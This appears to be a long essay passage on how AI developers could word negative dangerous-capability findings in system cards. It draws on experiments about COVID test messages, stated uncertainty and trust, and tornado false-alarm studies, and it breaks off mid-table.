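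The extra sentence also does not tell anyone how large the remaining risk is. In the diagram, 1% of people are infected and the test wrongly flags 1% of the uninfected. Out of 10,000 people, 50 infected and 9,801 uninfected people would test negative. Someone with a negative result would have about a 0.5% chance of being infected. "There is still a chance" would be just as true if that chance were 25%.

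The sentence also didn't change what people planned to do. Participants rated how likely they were to take precautions such as keeping their distance and wearing a mask, and the average was about 6.4 out of 7 whichever message they had read. England was in lockdown at the time, so the ratings had little room to rise. The experiment doesn't show whether the sentence would have made people more careful in normal times.

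The National Health Service used the findings to update its message to people in England who reported a negative rapid test. According to HPRU BSE's *Exploring the impact of COVID-19 testing messages on residual risk* (2023), a summary by the research unit behind the study, the new message is "likely to have improved" people's understanding. This is a reasonable inference from the experiment, but it is not based on measurements of what real recipients understood.

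### The same result in different official words

Recchia, Schneider and Freeman (2021), in *How do the UK public interpret COVID-19 test results?*, compared texts that governments were using. They told 1,744 people in the UK about John, who felt ill and had a 50% chance of having COVID-19 based on his symptoms. About half of the participants learned that his test was negative. They then read an explanation from an official British, American or New Zealand website, read a modified British text, or received no explanation.

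An ill person who tests negative should still stay at home. The first version of *How do the public interpret COVID-19 swab test results?* (2020) gives the share of each group who completely disagreed that John should isolate.

| Text | How it described a negative result | Completely disagreed that John should isolate |
|---|---|---|
| UK | "the test did not find coronavirus" | 17.4% |
| None | | 11.0% |
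| UK, modified | The virus "was not detected in the sample", with reasons why a test can miss it | 8.9% |
| US | "you probably were not infected" when the sample was taken | 5.1% |
| New Zealand | The person "was unlikely to be infectious", with a list of what the test cannot tell | 3.8% |

The British sentence claims the least if taken literally. It reports what the test found, not whether John is infected, much as a careful developer might write "our tests did not show this capability". But readers of the British text were the most likely to treat the result as final. Across positive and negative results, 19.8% of them said that John's chance of having the virus was exactly 0% or 100%, compared with 5.8% of readers of the New Zealand text.

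The British text did tell people who felt unwell to stay at home, but only as the fourth of five conditions. Before listing them, it told people with a negative test that they did not have to isolate if all five held. Some readers probably remembered the permission and forgot the condition. Readers can easily misread "below the threshold" in the same way when the qualifications come several paragraphs later.

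The texts differed in many ways, including length, so we can't tell from the experiment which sentence made the difference. The gap between the British text and no text was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. The New Zealand text did significantly better than no text, but the modified British text did not, even though it explained how tests go wrong. Explaining why a test might miss something apparently doesn't tell people what to do about it.

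The average answers did not show any of this. After a negative result, people put John's chance of having the virus at 38% on average, and the text they had read made no significant difference. The researchers cite an estimate that the correct figure was about 24%, so the average participant was too cautious, even though a minority were certain that John was fine. Many participants answered about 50%, which often means "I don't know", so the average is not very informative. Someone testing the summary of a system card should likewise count the readers who are certain after reading it, because they are the most likely to quote it as proof.

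People found the New Zealand text the hardest to understand, and trusted the test result slightly less after reading it than after reading the British one. Some of the same researchers have also used announcements about vaccines to study loss of trust.

The name of a test can matter as much as the explanation. In *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, Waller, Rubin and colleagues (2020) described a test for antibodies, which are signs of a past infection, to 1,204 British adults, calling it an "antibody" test for some and an "immunity" test for others. All the descriptions said no test is 100% effective and people with antibodies would have a lower risk of infection. Still, 19.1% of those who read "immunity" thought a result showing antibodies meant no risk, compared with 9.8% of those who read "antibody". Calling the result a "passport" or a "certificate" made no significant difference.

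When Waller and colleagues asked for the risk as a percentage in the same experiment, only 5% of participants answered zero. The median answer among those who had just chosen "no risk" was 12.5%. Some people evidently use "no risk" to mean a risk too small to worry about, so these experiments may exaggerate how many people believe that a test has ruled something out completely.

### From understanding to action

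False reassurance does the most harm when it changes what people do. In *Assessing How Consumers Interpret and Act on Results*, Woloshin, Dewitt and colleagues (2022) gave some American adults the instructions for a home test that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. They gave others instructions they had written themselves, which set out the alternatives clearly and had been tested in draft on potential users. A third group got no instructions. Each person then imagined being someone with or without symptoms, and with or without recent contact with an infected person.

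People with symptoms or a recent contact should still have quarantined after a negative result. Of those given the official instructions, 33% failed to do so, compared with 14% of those given the redesigned instructions and 24% of those given none. The analysis included only 338 participants, and the difference between the official instructions and none could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the redesigned instructions worked better than the official ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of 6 to 31 percentage points.

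The official instructions may have caused the opposite mistake too. Among people with neither symptoms nor a contact, 31% of those who read them chose an unnecessary quarantine, compared with 10% of those who read nothing, though this difference was not statistically significant either. The instructions might fail both groups because, as Woloshin said in an interview quoted in CIDRAP's *It's easy to misinterpret at-home COVID test results, data show*, they "don't account for pretest probability at all", meaning how likely someone was to be infected before taking the test.

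Better explanations do not reliably lead to better decisions. In *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests*, Li, Kalra and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 226 Australian participants a simple illustrated account of how accurate a home test is. When asked to imagine a negative test, a sore throat and a recent dinner with infected people, 63% of those who had seen the account said they would stay at home, compared with 49% of those given no accuracy information. The interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 30, so the result doesn't show whether the account helped. In another scenario, people who had seen it were less likely to say they would avoid visiting vulnerable people.

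These studies all used imaginary results. For *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018) interviewed 26 people in Scotland and England who had received a negative bowel cancer screening result and later learned they had the disease. They had understood the result as an "all clear" or said they had "passed". When symptoms appeared, most did not suspect cancer, and many did not think about the test at all. Some who did remember it took their symptoms less seriously, and a few said the result had contributed to their delay in seeing a doctor.

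The screening programme had sent a warning with its results. One man who had taken comfort from each negative result acknowledged that the letter "does say clearly" to see a doctor about symptoms. People who had taken the test recently seemed more likely to remember this advice. The interviews can't show how often a negative result delays a diagnosis, because everyone interviewed had cancer. Barnett and colleagues also found no strong sign that the result was the main cause of any delay. But the interviews suggest that people can still feel reassured after they have forgotten the warning. A politician who recalls a system card a year later may similarly remember its conclusion without the qualifications.

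Other people make the opposite mistake and dismiss negative results altogether. *The social media response to twice-weekly mass asymptomatic testing in England* quotes people who rejected testing because a negative result could be out of date the next day. One wrote that such a test "proves nothing" except that the person probably wasn't infected when they took it. That is useful to know, and a writer who tries too hard to prevent false reassurance may lead people to ignore it.

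Even if everyone understands a negative result, an institution can still rely on it too much. *Sense and sensitivity*, a paper on the ethics of mass testing, argues against exempting people from restrictions on the basis of negative results from a test that misses many infections. A developer takes a similar risk if it removes a safeguard because a weak test found nothing, however well it describes the test.

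### What does "no evidence" mean?

In a statement like "We found no evidence that the model can do this", the phrase "no evidence" can mean that somebody looked carefully and found nothing, or that nobody looked. In a 2021 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised science journalists for using the phrase both for plausible claims that nobody has tested and for claims that research has refuted. A reader who has often seen it attached to debunked rumours may assume that an untested danger is a rumour too. This was one of the problems with some official statements about the new coronavirus in January 2020.

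Even when somebody has looked, readers cannot tell from the phrase whether the search could have found anything. For example, Batteux and colleagues, who tested the extra sentence about residual risk, write that better messages improved understanding "without evidence" that they made tests seem less accurate or put people off testing. They had asked about both. The extra sentence lowered the average rating of accuracy by only 0.1 on a seven-point scale, though the ratings could have fallen much further. This is fairly good evidence that the sentence did no great harm.

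They could also have truthfully written that there was no evidence the sentence made people more careful. That would have been almost uninformative, because nearly everyone already planned to take every precaution.

None of the experiments above tested the phrase "no evidence". The closest wording is the British "the test did not find coronavirus", which makes clear that a test was done. If people treat even that result as final, "no evidence" is unlikely to make them more cautious, though this is an untested guess.

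Developers use similar phrases. When OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of dangerous biological ability in ChatGPT agent, for example, it meant that its tests had left the question open. Someone who saw only that phrase could think OpenAI had investigated the danger and ruled it out. "We tested this and could not settle it" would be harder to misread. If a developer has not tested for a danger, "we did not test this" is better than any sentence containing the word "evidence".

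### From patients to readers of AI reports

A patient usually gets one result from a test whose error rate researchers have measured. A system card contains dozens of results, and the developer rarely knows how often its tests miss a capability. The New Zealand health ministry could report that test kits had detected the virus more than 95% of the time in a laboratory study, and warn that they do worse in the real world. To report a detection rate like that, a developer would first need positive controls, which are models known to have the capability.

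Patients also know something about their own risk before the test. John had a 50% chance of being infected before his test and still had about a 24% chance after a negative result, while someone without symptoms might go from 1% to 0.5%. Readers of an AI report also need to know how likely the model was to have the capability before the test, and few outside the field could judge that themselves. A test that finds nothing is more reassuring for a small model that struggles with basic biology than for one that beats experts at virology, even if a developer describes both results in the same words.

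The advice differs too, because a health service can tell an ill person to stay at home whatever the test says, but there is no equally simple instruction for people told that a model is below a threshold. A customer may have nothing to do, while a legislator may have to decide whether to support a new rule. Woloshin and colleagues' redesigned instructions matched the advice to the person's situation, so their success may be hard to reproduce in a document for everyone.

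Readers may also be more suspicious of an AI company than of a health service, because the company is selling the model. This suspicion could protect them from false reassurance or lead them to dismiss a sound result. Recchia and colleagues' participants trusted negative results less than positive ones even when given no explanation of the test. People might likewise believe a developer's warning more readily than its reassurance, but the comparison is uncertain because a company could also have commercial reasons to exaggerate what its model can do.

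In both medicine and AI, readers learn that a test did not find something and have to judge how likely it is to be there anyway. So some readers of AI reports will probably miss a risk that the text only implies, and a plain sentence about it will probably help. We can't tell from the medical experiments how many readers will make this mistake, or whether a journalist who shortens the report will keep the sentence.

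A developer could find out at little cost. Batteux and colleagues recruited their participants in four days and paid them £2.10 each, or about £2,500 in total. In a similar experiment, the developer could show people different versions of a negative finding and ask them whether the model lacks the ability, whether the tests could have missed it, and whether the overall risk is low. A few months later, it could show the same people a warning about a newer model and check whether those who had read the more confident version were less likely to believe it.

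## Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

If a developer admits that its tests may have missed something, readers could see it as honest, incompetent, or both. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information and Subsequent Treatment Decision*, earlier research found that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but, at least to some people, less competent.

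People may trust a number, such as a test score, less but still trust whoever published it. Or they may trust the publisher at first and stop when the finding proves wrong. Most experiments end too early to measure this later loss of trust, which matters most to a developer that may need people to believe a warning next year.

### Ranges and vague hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, that measured people's first reactions. In the first experiment, participants read a figure from an official report about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text said that 1,484,000 people were out of work. Some participants also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty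 around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows average trust across all three topics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly change trust in the number or in the source, while the vague sentence lowered both. In the other three experiments, the vague sentence again lowered trust in the number but did not significantly lower trust in the source.

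When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) The vague sentence also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range hardly affected it.

Small differences in format mattered too. In one experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly lower trust in that number, but giving the range without the central figure did. People who read "an estimated 116,000" did not see the number as more uncertain than those who read "116,000" did.

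In October 2019, the researchers also worked with *BBC News* to show visitors to its website different versions of a real article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered a survey. Those who saw a range with the unemployment rate (3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%") considered the figure more uncertain than those who saw only "3.9%", but trusted it and the statisticians about as much. The respondents were volunteers, mostly men, and already trusted the statisticians, so other readers might react differently.

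*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison in the spring of 2020 with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The vague statement also lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points.

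The range had no significant effect on trust in the source. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.12 points to a gain of 0.01, which rules out all but a very small loss. This is much stronger evidence than a nonsignificant result usually provides.

Lower trust in a number is not necessarily bad. Someone who learns that 17% could be 34% should rely on the 17% figure less, as van der Bles and colleagues point out about their own results. A developer that reports a weak test should likewise want its readers to be less sure of the result.

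Ranges may preserve trust partly because people don't take in how much uncertainty a range expresses. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, doubling or quadrupling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Kerr and colleagues told about half of 2,309 people in the UK that about 555 people a day were dying of COVID-19, and gave the rest a forecast of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Adding a range did not make either figure seem more uncertain, even though the forecast's range ran from 371 to 1,081.

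A developer could quote a very wide range to make its finding harder to prove wrong, and lose little trust by doing so. Readers need a sentence explaining what the range means, such as whether it includes a success rate high enough to be dangerous.

### What happens when the source is wrong?

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested how people react when new evidence contradicts an announcement. In November 2020, they asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government health representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine on the news. Each person read one of two versions, chosen at random.

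| | Confident version | Hedged version |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | "60% effective" | "between 50% and 70% effective" |
| Reason for the uncertainty | None | The data did not allow a more precise estimate |
| Will it work for you? | "a very good chance" | "a chance" |
| Infections | The vaccine "will significantly drive down" the rate | The vaccine "will hopefully drive down" the rate |
| Restrictions | "we will be able to remove" them | "we may be able to remove" them |

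The hedged version added that there might be things "we don't know yet" and called the vaccine "the best available option". Participants then imagined looking up the most reliable research a week later and finding that the vaccine was "nearer to 40% effective". Both versions were wrong, because 40% is also below the hedged range.

Before this news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to take the vaccine. Afterwards, trust fell in both groups, but further among people who had read the confident version. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.56).

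This effect is modest. If trust scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the hedged group would end up trusting the representative more than a random person from the confident group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. Willingness to take the vaccine also fell further in the confident group, though the groups' final levels were not significantly different.

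Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't show which part of the hedged version helped. It could have been the range, the reason for it or the cautious tone. The confident speaker also promised more, so people may have been reacting to the exaggeration rather than to the missing range.

The experiment also used a single imaginary announcement, which was contradicted minutes later. If a system card's finding is contradicted after a year, readers may have forgotten the hedge, or even the finding.

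The participants had little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic, with an average rating of 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people might see uncertainty as honesty in a politician but as incompetence in a doctor. Readers who distrust AI companies may react to them as they would to politicians, but nobody has tested this.

In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns came closer to isolating the effect of the range. They gave 2,165 British adults estimates of how safe or effective a hypothetical vaccine was, and varied only whether the estimates came with a confidence interval. The interval did not significantly lower belief in the estimates or willingness to take the vaccine.

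The participants then received an update with worse figures, which were just inside the interval. Those who had seen the interval reacted less negatively. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure trust in the source, so their result shows only that an interval can protect confidence in the vaccine. It also doesn't show how people given only an interval would react if the bad news fell outside it.

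These announcements were about how well a vaccine worked. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested an announcement much closer to a negative finding. The 800 participants read a fictitious statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation, and later learned that new data showed a link. The authority lost less trust if it had expressed uncertainty in the first statement.

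Some participants also read a reason for the uncertainty. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), one reason was that few people had received the vaccine so far, and another was that tracking patients' outcomes was messy. An AI developer could give similar reasons, such as too few trials or weak elicitation.

In the experiment, giving a reason for the uncertainty did not appear to harm trust, but this doesn't mean it helped. A developer should still give the reason, because readers who know that a test was small can ask for a larger one. Charlotte Dries told Undark that the experiment had "a very artificial setup", and its participants were mostly young and educated.

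People may react similarly to machines. In an experiment with artificial teammates, *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* found that people lost less trust in an agent after it made a mistake if its advice had included a measure of uncertainty.

A developer that has been wrong once needs people to believe what it says next. None of these experiments tested whether participants believed a new message from the same source. They measured how much people trusted the source or the product, and someone who gives a lower rating might still heed a serious warning.

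### When does an admission backfire?

On average, admitting uncertainty makes little difference to people's first reactions. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had individually found no effect on trust in the source, and found no overall effect. Most of the studies used fictitious communicators, so the results may not apply to well-known companies that people already like or dislike. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations.

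Some admissions do lower trust, however. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection as a defence against COVID-19. People told that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information 0.25 standard deviations less than people who saw no label. In one of the two experiments, the "low" group also said they were less likely to wear eye protection than people told the quality was "high". People who saw no label reacted much as if the evidence were good.

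If labeling evidence as weak makes it less persuasive, that is a problem for a health official who wants people to take precautions before there is good evidence. The same effect would be useful for a negative finding, because a weak test should reassure people less. If a developer doesn't mention that its tests were weak, readers may assume they were strong. But an honest label could make a later warning less effective if that warning also rests on weak evidence.

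Very vague or sweeping hedges have also reduced trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review by two Canadian government researchers, describes an experiment in Spain about an imaginary flu outbreak. People trusted the health ministry less when it used uncertain language, even if it added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks. Batteux and colleagues suspect the wording was too vague, with phrases such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be".

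In another experiment in the review, a scientist lost trust after describing a study's estimate of long COVID prevalence as "of limited significance". Someone who hedges this strongly has almost withdrawn the estimate, so readers may wonder why the scientist mentioned it at all.

People may also react badly when the uncertainty has no clear limit. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues tested forecasts of sea level rise in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019). Adding a best case and a worst case raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points (Stanford News, 2019). But trust declined when the scientists acknowledged the full extent of the uncertainty, including that storms could make the effects worse.

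A developer has the same difficulty, because the upper bound from its failed trials doesn't account for the possibility that the trials didn't bring out the model's full ability. It should mention this limitation even if readers trust it slightly less.

Open disagreement can damage credibility more than shared uncertainty does. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, participants rated sources about half a standard deviation less credible when the sources conflicted than when their information was ambiguous. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes a similar result when experts contradict each other rather than all agreeing that there is uncertainty.

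A public dispute between a developer and an outside evaluator could therefore reduce trust in both. They could limit the damage by jointly stating which questions they agree the tests left open. Where they disagree, they should still say so, since readers can't judge a finding properly if they don't know that an expert disputes it.

*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that admitting uncertainty reduced trust more among people whose existing beliefs matched the evidence.

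*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive texts with balanced ones that included risks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. People on average trusted the two texts about equally when the topic was COVID-19 vaccines, and trusted the balanced text more when it was nuclear power. On both topics, people with negative or neutral views found the balanced text more trustworthy. In the vaccine study, only the most enthusiastic 14% or so trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

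If AI is similar, a balanced negative finding would be most persuasive to people who already suspect the model is dangerous. These people may also be the most likely to accuse a developer of hiding something.

But the persuasive text on nuclear power won more support for it, even though people trusted the text less. So a company that mainly wants support for its next release has a reason to leave out the uncertainty.

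### What should a developer admit?

These experiments support giving a central figure with a range rather than saying there is "some uncertainty". For example, a developer could write "The model succeeded in none of 50 attempts. Its true success rate in this test could be as high as about 6%." Nobody seems to have tested how readers respond to a range that starts at zero, and some may remember only the zero.

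In its September summary, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. That wording is almost exactly the kind that did worst in the experiments. It is harder to put a range on a verdict like this than on an unemployment figure, because the verdict is a judgment rather than a measurement. Anthropic could instead give its estimate of the probability that the model is above the threshold, or report how widely its experts' ratings varied. The experiments with ranges around official statistics don't show how readers would react to either.

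A report should give a specific reason for its uncertainty. "We ran only 50 attempts, and better tools might raise the success rate" gives readers much more information than "testing has limitations". If someone later gets the model to succeed with better tools, the correction will also be easier to understand, because the developer will already have named the cause.

A developer can also prepare readers for the finding to change. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which reminders that COVID-19 guidance had changed did less damage to experts' credibility if people had first read that change was expected and a sign of scientific progress. The flu experiment suggests that a similar explanation may not work if it comes with the uncertain message, so timing could matter. A developer could explain in its safety policy, before it has any result to defend, that later tests often find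 abilities that earlier ones missed.

Gretton and Mastroianni call for more attention to long-term effects and know of no research on whether repeated messages of uncertainty affect trust. The gap is serious for AI developers, which may publish several similar negative findings in a year. Repetition might help by teaching readers to expect corrections, or readers might stop noticing the hedge, as they apparently fail to notice the word "estimated". Readers of system cards also have little chance to learn how often the uncertainty turns out to matter, unlike people who check a daily weather forecast.

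Researchers could test whether repeating the same hedge weakens later warnings. Two groups would read a negative finding every few months, one with the same hedge each time and the other with an updated range and an explanation of what had changed. Both groups would then read that the developer can no longer rule the capability out. If the first group were less likely to notice the change or take it seriously, repeating the hedge would have weakened the warning, even if that group still said it trusted the developer.

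## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Weather services have much better data on false alarms than AI developers do, because they issue warnings often and can check afterwards whether each one was right. About three quarters of US tornado warnings were false alarms in the periods researchers have studied, so tornado warnings are a good place to look for evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

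### Two error rates

The US National Weather Service sorts its results by whether it issued a warning and whether a tornado occurred. The figures below are invented, but they roughly match its real error rates. Of 1,000 storms, 100 produce a tornado.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 70 hits | 210 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 30 misses | 690 correct decisions not to warn |

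The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false:

false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 210 / 280 = 75%

The hit rate is the share of tornadoes that had a warning:

hits / (hits + misses) = 70 / 100 = 70%

Competent forecasters can have a false alarm ratio of 75%. These forecasters made the right call on 760 of the 1,000 storms. Their ratio is high because tornadoes are rare and forecasters would rather warn too often than miss one.

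Forecasters can change both rates by changing how much evidence they require before issuing a warning. Suppose 80 of the storms show strong signs of a tornado and 40 of those produce one. Another 200 show moderate signs and produce 30 tornadoes, and 400 show weak signs and produce 20. The last 320 show no signs but produce 10.

| Forecasters warn if the signs are | Warnings | Hits | False-alarm ratio | Hit rate |
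|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| Strong or moderate | 280 | 70 | 75% | 70% |
| Strong, moderate or weak | 680 | 90 | 87% | 90% |

With the same skill and equipment, forecasters can reduce false alarms only by missing more tornadoes. They need better radar or a better understanding of storms to reduce both.

The real record shows the same trade-off. Glahn (2005) summarises an analysis which found that the hit rate rose during the 1990s and the false-alarm ratio rose slightly, as if forecasters had begun to warn on weaker evidence. After 2012 the Weather Service put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, and both rates fell, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*

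The best threshold for a warning depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If being caught in the open is a hundred times worse than sheltering unnecessarily, people should shelter whenever the chance of a tornado is above 1%, even though nearly all warnings at that level would be false. Real warning services require more evidence before issuing a warning than this kind of calculation suggests. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a modelling study of flood warnings, argues that the services' thresholds make sense only if false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings.

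Similarly, an AI developer that warns whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability will miss few dangerous models but raise many false alarms. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how people react to the false alarms.

### Three studies that disagree

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, other things being equal. Casualties are the outcome that matters most, but they are only indirect evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because the study did not observe whether anyone ignored one.

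In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents of counties that had recently had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. They finished the interviews for each event within a month. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties where a higher share of tornado warnings had been false alarms.

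Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys about tornado warnings in twelve southeastern US states in 2016. They used each person's postal code to find the county's false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, over the previous five years. They found no significant link between that ratio and how people said they had responded to warnings.

| | Simmons and Sutter | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
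|---|---|---|---|
| Data | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | 804 people, after 17 events in 2008–2010 | 4,162 people, 2016 |
| Outcome | Deaths and injuries | Actions in the past few weeks | Actions during a past tornado |
| Result of a higher false-alarm ratio | 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries for each standard deviation | 18% lower odds of taking any action for each 10 percentage points | No significant effect |

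The surveys that found no significant effect were large enough to rule out one as big as Trainor and colleagues found. The published coefficients imply that with a false-alarm ratio 10 points higher, the odds of taking action were between 3% lower and 15% higher in the first two surveys, and between 6% lower and 13% higher in the other two. Trainor and colleagues found an 18% drop, with an interval from about 6% to 29% lower. The two studies' estimates therefore conflict, unless the studies were measuring different things.

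Both results are open to doubt. Everyone in a county has the same false-alarm ratio, so Trainor and colleagues were in effect comparing 17 counties. The events in those counties ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes, and the regression did not account for this. In two counties the event was a false alarm, which would have raised the county's ratio and given residents less reason to shelter. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part. They call for "significant caution" about the result.

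Lim and colleagues had the opposite problem, because the false alarm ratios in their data were high almost everywhere. The average was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. If people stop paying attention somewhere between 50% and 80%, a study of places that are nearly all above 80% would miss it. The average county also had only about 13 warnings, so a single tornado could move its ratio by 8 points, and random error of this kind tends to hide a real relationship.

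The places themselves may also differ. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) point out in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* that forecast accuracy, income, background risk and attitudes to risk all vary with where people live. Simmons and Sutter took account of many differences between tornadoes, but an observational study can't account for every difference.

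Whether forecasters should warn more often depends on how much false alarms reduce response. In the invented example, suppose half of the people in a tornado's path act on a warning when the false alarm ratio is 75%. Since 70% of tornadoes have a warning, 35% of the people in danger act. If forecasters also warn on weak signs, the hit rate rises to 90% and the false alarm ratio to 87%. Based on Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action, the share of people who respond to a warning then falls to about 44%. The extra warnings are still worth issuing, because the share of people in danger who act rises from 35% to 40%.

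But the same researchers found that the odds of sheltering fell more steeply, by about 39% for each 10 points. If that estimate applies, only about 36% respond and 32% of those in danger act, so the extra warnings do harm. Simmons and Sutter concluded from their casualty data that the two effects roughly cancel out, and that the Weather Service could not save lives by trading one error for the other. Lim and colleagues recommend that forecasters who are unsure should issue the warning.

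### What people count as a false alarm

Residents don't seem to know how often their warnings are false. Participants in Lim and colleagues' surveys estimated that 39% of warnings were false on average, less than half the true figure, and their estimates did not correlate with their county's record. In the telephone interviews, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings were false. The Weather Service does not announce that a warning was false or explain why, so people have to work it out for themselves.

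People who trusted their local forecasters more thought there were fewer false alarms. This may be because trust makes people forgive errors, or because noticing errors reduces trust.

It is unclear how the false alarm ratio could change people's behaviour if they don't know what it is. They might learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, or some other difference between the counties might explain the link. Trainor and colleagues accept that part of the explanation is missing. Lim and colleagues even found that people who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to take action. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms and respond more often, but the surveys can't confirm this.

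People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, and some in this group said that forecasters had lied. The first group might forgive a false alarm that the second group would hold against the forecaster.

The official definition is also stricter than many people's. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or at a different time, or if nobody can confirm that it happened. A resident who sees a tornado destroy the next town probably won't feel misled. *False Alarms and Close Calls*, a 2007 paper by Barnes and colleagues that influenced the later studies, proposed judging warnings on a continuum that includes near misses. Similarly, a warning about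 an AI model that turns out to be just below a threshold would be wrong by the strict definition, but much closer to the truth than a warning about a model that struggles with basic biology.

Explaining a false alarm may make people less likely to ignore later warnings. Mackie (2023) says in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a University College London briefing note, that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as before. But repeated false alarms, according to Mackie, can make warnings less effective over time.

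People make mixed predictions about how they would respond to warnings after a false alarm. Of Lim and colleagues' participants, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of them, so some evidently expected to do both. Participants also reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, but not more anger. These answers are weak evidence of what they would do in a storm.

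Of the respondents, 55% said they would look for more information before acting. A resident of Carnation, where a siren had repeatedly sounded false alarms, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Waiting can be fatal when a tornado is minutes away, but a legislator who responds to a warning about an AI model by asking for the test results is behaving sensibly, as long as the developer can provide them.

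### Experiments with false alarms and probabilities

Experiments can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In 2015 LeClerc and Joslyn, of the University of Washington, asked people to decide whether to salt roads before cold nights, and gave some of them advice from a computer. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that people were moderately less likely to follow the advice when it included nine more false alarms, so that 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were unnecessary.

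Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that a lower false-alarm ratio did not significantly increase compliance. According to Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, people complied less when the advice gave fewer false alarms but missed more freezing nights. Stating the probability of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms, and it also made false alarms less damaging to trust and compliance.

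Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 2,000 people in the UK. Participants played ten "seasons", each either normal or extreme. They began each season with 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all in an extreme season unless they had bought protection. Before each season they saw a forecast giving the chance that it would be extreme, with a warning if that chance was 60% or more. They then stated the most they would pay for protection. At the end, a computer picked one season and paid them according to its result.

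For the first nine seasons, the researchers randomly assigned each person a forecasting system that was accurate, often raised false alarms, or often missed extreme seasons. Nobody knew which kind they had. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast, so differences in what they would pay came from their earlier experience.

| System in the first nine seasons | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a missed alarm | Average offer after a warning | Average offer after no warning |
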